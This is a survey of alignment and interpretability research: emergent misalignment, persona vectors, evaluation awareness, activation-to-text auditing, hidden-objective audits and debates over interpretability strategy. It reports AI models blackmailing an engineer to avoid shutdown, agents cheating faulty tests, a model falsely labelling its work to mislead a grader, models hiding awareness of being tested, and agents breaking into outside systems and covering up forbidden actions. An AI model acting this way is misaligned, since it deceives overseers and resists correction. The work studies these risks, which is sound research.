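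Marks and colleagues describe two related findings from 2025. Chen and colleagues identified "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A model moves along the same direction whether a prompt or further training brings out the trait. Lu and colleagues found an "assistant axis" with the trained Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations alone can make it drift that way. The axis already exists in pretrained models, as the theory would predict. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports the same about emotions, which probes can read as accurately in pretrained models as in fine-tuned ones.

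Steering alone would be weak evidence, because parasite features can also change a model's output. Weakening the toxic persona feature improved models that were already misaligned, which is more persuasive because it suggests that they were using the feature. The evidence may still be biased toward the theory of Marks and colleagues, who point out that representations left over from pretraining might be easier to interpret than ones the model learned later.

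Costa and Vicente think a switch to a darker character only partly explains the effects of harmful training. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different characters, repeating each question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers as the same character also became less consistent. Harmful training seems to damage a model's ability to play distinct characters, which would make the model harder to describe by its traits.

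### Small changes in the prompt

Emergent misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate with this formatting was 31.2%.

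Even a trivial cue in the prompt can bring out misaligned answers. The researchers trained another version of GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The educational control also caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 became significantly misaligned after that training if the prompt said that the task was for educational purposes.

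Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". This description is reasonable, but it changes what we can predict from a trait. The model was well behaved in ordinary conversation but not when the context was a fishing trip. Predicting this failure required knowing about the recipes, and knowing the model's character would not have helped.

Rewording can disrupt even simple persona effects. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told small open models what kind of person to be, changed one attribute at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how far each change shifted the choice between two answers. They then estimated how much fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. In the clearest case, OLMo-3, these separate estimates predicted answers to new questions slightly better than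 a single estimate for all attributes.

Estimates from a different model usually did not help. With only their overall strength adjusted, they did worse than the single estimate in 40 of 42 comparisons. Rewording the prompt also made old estimates less accurate than new ones in all six model pairs tested, although changing only the examples in the prompt often did not reduce their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable". They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the leading models may be more consistent.

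### Teaching reasons instead of answers

If the Assistant is a character, training that improves its character should also improve its behavior in situations unlike the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such dilemmas.

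They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. They achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a separate automated audit of its behavior, though the conversations were much less like the original test.

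In another experiment, they trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. They had expected such stories to help because they thought a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs act, much of it from science fiction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

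These are better tests of the persona account than the original discovery, because the researchers used the account to choose what to try. They are still not ideal, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and wrote mainly about the ones that worked. They also found that some training did not carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

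### The same model, alone and in a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether a model's tendencies stay the same when its situation changes. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected. He preregistered all 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, and gave a range for each predicted result.

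Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights were the same in both cases, so describing the model as one that rarely cheats, based on tests of it alone, would have led to badly wrong predictions about agents that saw an accepted cheat.

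Vaid's theory about why came from research showing that people are more likely to break a rule if they have seen others break it with approval. If the same is true of agents, they should copy a cheat more often when it is labeled as approved. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but only 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. This drop was in the direction the theory predicted. But most agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which suggests that they copied partly because the record showed them code that worked.

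The habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, but much less so when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. With a fresh agent, the rate was 39%.

Stable differences between models may still exist. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and in two open models, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that Claude models are more honest in general.

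### Failures without a goal

A trait can explain a failure only if the model fails in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is 10, so all the error is from variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

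Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than small ones on easy questions and, if anything, more incoherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

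Critics objected to the word "incoherent" and to the paper's conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as extremely incoherent, though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. In the discussion, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the main finding, arguing that a hidden agenda would show up as bias because the model would reach the same unwanted outcome every time.

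That reply works only for tasks on which the model would act on its agenda. The tasks were mostly tests with a known right answer, and the researchers believed that none involved a badly chosen training goal. So the finding is about how models make mistakes on hard problems, and it doesn't show how often they would pursue a bad goal if training had given them one.

Inconsistent behavior also doesn't rule out traits, because a trait can predict how often something happens without predicting any single answer. The original model trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to most questions. Calling it "malicious" described well how it differed from the model before that training, even though the label predicted its next answer poorly.

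### Which regularities predicted something new?

Most of the successful predictions are comparative in this way. Researchers expected that stories about admirable AIs would reduce blackmail, that approval would increase copying, and that directions found in an unmodified model would affect later misalignment. Each time, the change went the way they expected. They also knew what they had changed in each case, whether the training, the situation or the activations.

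The persona account of insecure code began as a summary of a known result, but people have since used it to design training that works. Its explanations of human-like phrases and arithmetic slips still only summarize known results, as do statements such as "this model rarely cheats" unless they specify the conditions. Predictions of how often a model will misbehave in an unfamiliar setting have been the least accurate, as the fishing trip and the teams of programmers show.

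Models therefore have regularities at the level of traits, but the known ones are better for predicting what a change will do than for guaranteeing how a model will behave. Developers can use them to choose between two kinds of training, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a guarantee about its behavior.

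## What can a model's internals show that its behavior cannot?

Behavioral tests cover only some situations, and people who rely on them assume that the same pattern holds in the rest. That assumption can fail even after perfect results, because two different processes can give the same answers in every test and different answers later. Knowing which process produced the answers could help predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

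### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that is an extreme case of this possibility. He considers every series of sentences that people could type within an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered.

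Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation up to an hour long. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and so on. It can chat sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

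Block argued that a computer's intelligence could be its own even though people program every computer. Programmers could build in general ways of learning and solving problems, and the resulting answers would then belong to the machine. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers wrote that pun. Block compared the lookup machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also denied favoring human brains. He ruled out only certain processes, such as looking everything up, so Martians who processed information quite differently from us could still be intelligent. He admitted he couldn't say much about what an intelligent process needs.

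No real network could be Block's machine, because even trillions of weights can't store a separate reply to each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A model may still have memorized the answers to a published test, which is one reason researchers write new questions.

The argument is also about intelligence, and it matters less for safety. If two systems would give the same reply to every possible prompt, they are equally safe for their users. But safety researchers can try only a tiny sample of prompts, so they need to know about any difference in process that would eventually lead to different behavior.

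### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that its process doesn't match its own account of that process. Some features estimate the sum at around 92. Others get the last digit from what amounts to a memorized table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The same addition features were active in this conversation as before, so the model had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic in a different way. It can therefore have an ability without insight into how that ability works.

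The answer 95 fits both methods, and the model's explanation described the wrong one. A psychologist might have learned more by studying the model's mistakes, but arithmetic questions would not have revealed where else it uses the table. In a list of scientific references, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, but someone who saw only the correct date could think the model had remembered it. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

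Other models seem to add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Because the teams used different methods, they may have found different algorithms or described similar ones differently. A flexible search found a false "carry" variable in the same Llama model, so an internal explanation needs checking as much as the model's own account does.

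### What circuit tracing finds and misses

Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing. They built a substitute network from features, calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another on a single prompt, and dropped the weak connections. The resulting diagram of the steps that lead to the answer is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in that model and observing what changed.

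The method can distinguish processes that produce the same behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital. The diagram showed a shortcut and a two-step route operating together. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it was using the two-step route.

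The researchers also found that the model sometimes plans its rhymes. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. A reader could not tell from a finished poem whether the model had planned the rhyme or improvised it.

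These examples are selected successes from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which circuit tracing worked well, and even there it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't detect steps that work by changing what the model attends to, as an important step in finding the opposite of "small" seems to do.

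A method with these gaps can show that a model contains some mechanism, but not that it lacks a dangerous one. Researchers also need the model's behavior to validate the method. For Lindsey and colleagues, the most important check is how an intervention affects the model's actual output, partly because outputs are easy to interpret.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a more direct threat to the premise that behavioral regularities hold where safety matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The rate that testers observe is

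Pr(bad | test) = Pr(bad | aware) × Pr(aware | test) + Pr(bad | unaware) × Pr(unaware | test).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. If it mistakes real use for a test only 1% of the time, it will misbehave in 9.9% of real cases. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this higher rate, because they would only measure the 1% more precisely.

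Recognizing a test doesn't affect the result if the model behaves as it would have anyway. Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognizes tests and whether this changes its behavior. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and researchers can count these remarks. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers could ask it afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the question may prompt it to put together clues it had not used before, and it may not answer honestly.

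### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to detect unspoken awareness by translating a model's activations into English. Their method uses two further copies of the model. One receives the activations from a single token and writes a short description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers train the two together, and measure their success as

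1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that hides the real information in the choice of words. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

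The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned, although the text was about Korean historical records. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks covered only claims about the model's input text, and nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

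The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In a fictional scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention being tested, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

They then examined 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the method detected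 awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

To check that they were measuring awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how strongly the model represented being tested. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a similar control prompt. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

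This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with awareness, but the percentages mean little. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. These figures also don't show that Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse if it had not recognized the tests.

### Finding out why a model did something

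Internal evidence is often most useful when people can see what a model did but not why. In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. It might have been deceiving the user or relying on its own arithmetic. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

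In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Sometimes behavior is nearly enough to explain a model's answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt saying that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one. That comparison alone shows that the reward influenced the model, although the model never mentioned it. To learn something about how, the researchers edited descriptions of the model's activations to change "reward" to "penalty", converted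 them back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

Internals can also show a likely motive for suspicious behavior. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule of its task and labeled its work as if it had followed the rule. The descriptions of its internals presented the label as a way to mislead a grader, a motive its written output did not mention. A careful reader could have caught the false label from the output alone, but might have taken it for a mistake.

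### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing experiments test these methods against a known answer. Researchers give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had built for an earlier auditing experiment. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during fine-tuning.

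The model had acquired the objective in two stages. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models.

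Agents discovered the model's habits by talking to it. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and then read descriptions of the model's activations, which identified the habit as a known bias of reward models. Agents with these descriptions could find the objective without seeing any training data, whereas success in earlier experiments had depended on that data. But the descriptions did not help them find significantly more habits.

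Agents found the answer even more directly by searching the training data when they knew where to look. Those that could search only the pretraining documents often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from fine-tuning and spent their time there, but the descriptions did help them.

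The result is encouraging, but this objective was unusually easy to name because the model had been trained on documents that explicitly described it. An objective that developed by accident might have no ready-made name. The copies that wrote the descriptions also started with the suspect model's weights, so they could draw on its training. Descriptions of activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits but never reward models, so an auditor who examined only that layer would have missed the explanation.

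### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

The agents also had a sparse autoencoder, but it did not reliably help them, with or without training data. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to approximate each activation vector using a few features from a very large set, then interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

In the audits, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In the earlier experiment, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the documents about the invented study, so it may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. A concept that seldom appears in the training text may get no feature, which is a serious weakness when auditors are looking for something rare.

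Another difficulty is the amount of output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder works on one token at a time, and that many of its features concern grammar or particular words. If 50 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token response produces 50,000 feature activations to interpret.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program tried averaging the activations over a whole response first, which would reduce the 50,000 to 50. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a small Qwen model's ordinary activations and another on the averaged ones. They then compared the two on a conversation in which an AI assistant, asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, had answered "95". The first autoencoder's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the second's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles,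 which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

The averaged features lost some detail. When another model used them to pick the right response from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% when it used the ordinary features. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. They illustrate a familiar trade-off, in which the coarser description leaves out particular words but better describes the response as a whole.

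Using internal methods in training could also make them much less useful for audits. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that a model rewarded for activations that produce harmless-looking descriptions might learn to satisfy the reader of the descriptions. Behavioral tests have the same weakness when developers train on them.

### Would these methods detect a higher risk?

Companies now use several kinds of evidence to argue that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a chain of claims about the risk that misalignment in its models could cause a catastrophe. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any kinds of misalignment that might remain. One limitation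 it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on the weeks in which people had already used the model without a major incident. Evidence from real use avoids much of the problem with evaluation awareness, but it is available only after release, and a few weeks without a major incident reveal little about the risk of rare disasters.

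By October, METR had less confidence in the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

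Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Internal methods could help distinguish these possibilities, but so far they have been validated mostly on planted objectives and selected cases. If METR is right that limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, that reason will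 weaken as models improve.

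## Should alignment research favor behavioral science over reverse engineering?

The most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a whole network. If METR is right that the evidence about models' alignment is weak, researchers have to decide whether this work or another kind would most strengthen that evidence.

### The case for scaling down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott start from an argument much like Anderson's. Meteorologists don't trace every air molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. Language models also have huge numbers of parts with countless weak connections between them, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start with their higher-level properties.

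They also argue that an advanced model is probably too complex to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while people can work with only about a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could explain the model, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases in which no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones.

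This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a single ability can still have one. The problem of unusual cases applies equally to behavioral research, because a rule such as "this model refuses dangerous requests" is also a short description with exceptions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. In 2021, researchers reported that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and say people should put fewer resources into the field and plan as if it will fail. These failures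 are real, but Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote a year before the audits of Claude Opus 4.6, in which methods that examine the model's internals helped explain several odd behaviors.

### A third option

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, rather than behavioral science, as the alternative to reverse engineering. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. For example, researchers can run a model on honest and dishonest statements, find the pattern that distinguishes them, and then strengthen or weaken it. The persona vectors that Chen and colleagues found are patterns of this kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest, more resistant to adversarial attacks, and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

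Hendrycks's essay points out that models often keep most of their behavior when someone removes entire layers. This suggests that a single component reveals little on its own, but something in the network still has to compute the patterns. The essay also compares the failures of other methods with the successes of representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop.

Researchers can therefore study at least three levels: behavior, representations that extend across the network, and circuits. The argument from complex systems supports studying a level above circuits, but it doesn't determine which one.

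The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count representation engineering as mechanistic. They use the word for any coordinated attempt to discover how the parts a system has learned work together. They contrast this with popular methods that explain one decision at a time, for instance by highlighting the features that influenced it. Such methods don't reveal how the system would respond to new inputs.

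One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. They say no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake. Behavioral tests were still useful, since anyone who suspects the weakness can check for it with pen and paper.

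Supporters of reverse engineering mainly cite the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet a few English sentences can describe its algorithm. The researchers checked that its neurons respond to curves of any color, then built a replacement circuit by setting the weights by hand to match their explanation. The replacement responded to images in much the same way as the original. This was a severe test because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work.

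But a curve is much easier to define than deception, and Kästner and Crook accept that this kind of research can take far more time and labor. They argue for understanding how the whole system works from the inside, and studying representations could contribute to that as much as studying circuits.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for much more interpretability research. He accepts that talking to a model can be informative, but compares testing for deception this way to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power.

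He also wants the scan to be independent of training. Training a model to behave well may teach it only to look well behaved, but if developers never train it on the scan's results, the scan can act like a hidden exam. This argument doesn't require the scan to analyze circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a real MRI shows blood flow in areas of the brain and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think the comparison supports their own approach.

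Amodei bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. That is a reason to work faster, but also to prefer methods that already give useful results.

### What interpretability teams now do

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since moved away from complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained their team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with progress toward full understanding, both their own and others'. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behavior that now matters most, which is large models acting as agents and reasoning at length before answering.

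Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened its awareness of being tested, using a subtraction like the one they later tried on Opus 4.6, misbehavior rose to about 8%. They did not need to trace a circuit to do this. It is hard to be sure in such experiments, however, that the intervention had no side effects.

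The team calls its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a task they can measure on today's models and that resembles a real safety problem, such as finding a hidden goal someone has planted. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

Some work called interpretability is behavioral science. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a rigorous investigation of a model need not use its internals. For example, to find out whether one sentence in a model's reasoning matters, researchers can restart the model 100 times just before the sentence and 100 times just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer.

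*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The main aim of Lindsey's team had been to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now gives more attention to work that should help safety within about 18 months, and to studying models at several levels of abstraction.

However, Lindsey thinks internal methods are becoming more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

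Both teams had spent years on reverse engineering before they pulled back from it. This is good evidence that the work has produced results slowly, but weaker evidence that complete reverse engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind's team still calls reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop working on it.

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team defends reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding why a safety method works should help people judge whether it will work on later models.

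He thinks progress has been faster than the critics suggest. A 2022 explanation of how a small model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has explained behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that they trained to be easy to interpret. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

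A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. This is a fair warning against funding only work with an obvious use. But famous successes are a biased sample, and most curiosity-driven projects don't lead to anything as important. Google DeepMind's team allows such projects, though it aims to check after two weeks whether they have led to anything testable.

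### Comparing the three options

Behavioral experiments need only prompts, answers and a way to score them. Methods based on representations can require almost as few resources. A probe mostly reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it can monitor far more conversations than a person could read. Circuit analysis has usually required the most resources, as the months spent on Chinchilla illustrate.

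Outsiders usually can't study the internals of the leading models, and they may not even be able to test how the newest ones behave. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not question the main model involved. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The public therefore can't experiment on those models either.

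Behavioral tests carry over to a new architecture better than knowledge of particular circuits does, as the imaginary Newformer illustrates. Representation methods would probably work on any network with readable activations, but researchers would have to find the patterns again. One common behavioral method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, would not work if future models reason in vectors instead of words, as Google DeepMind expects.

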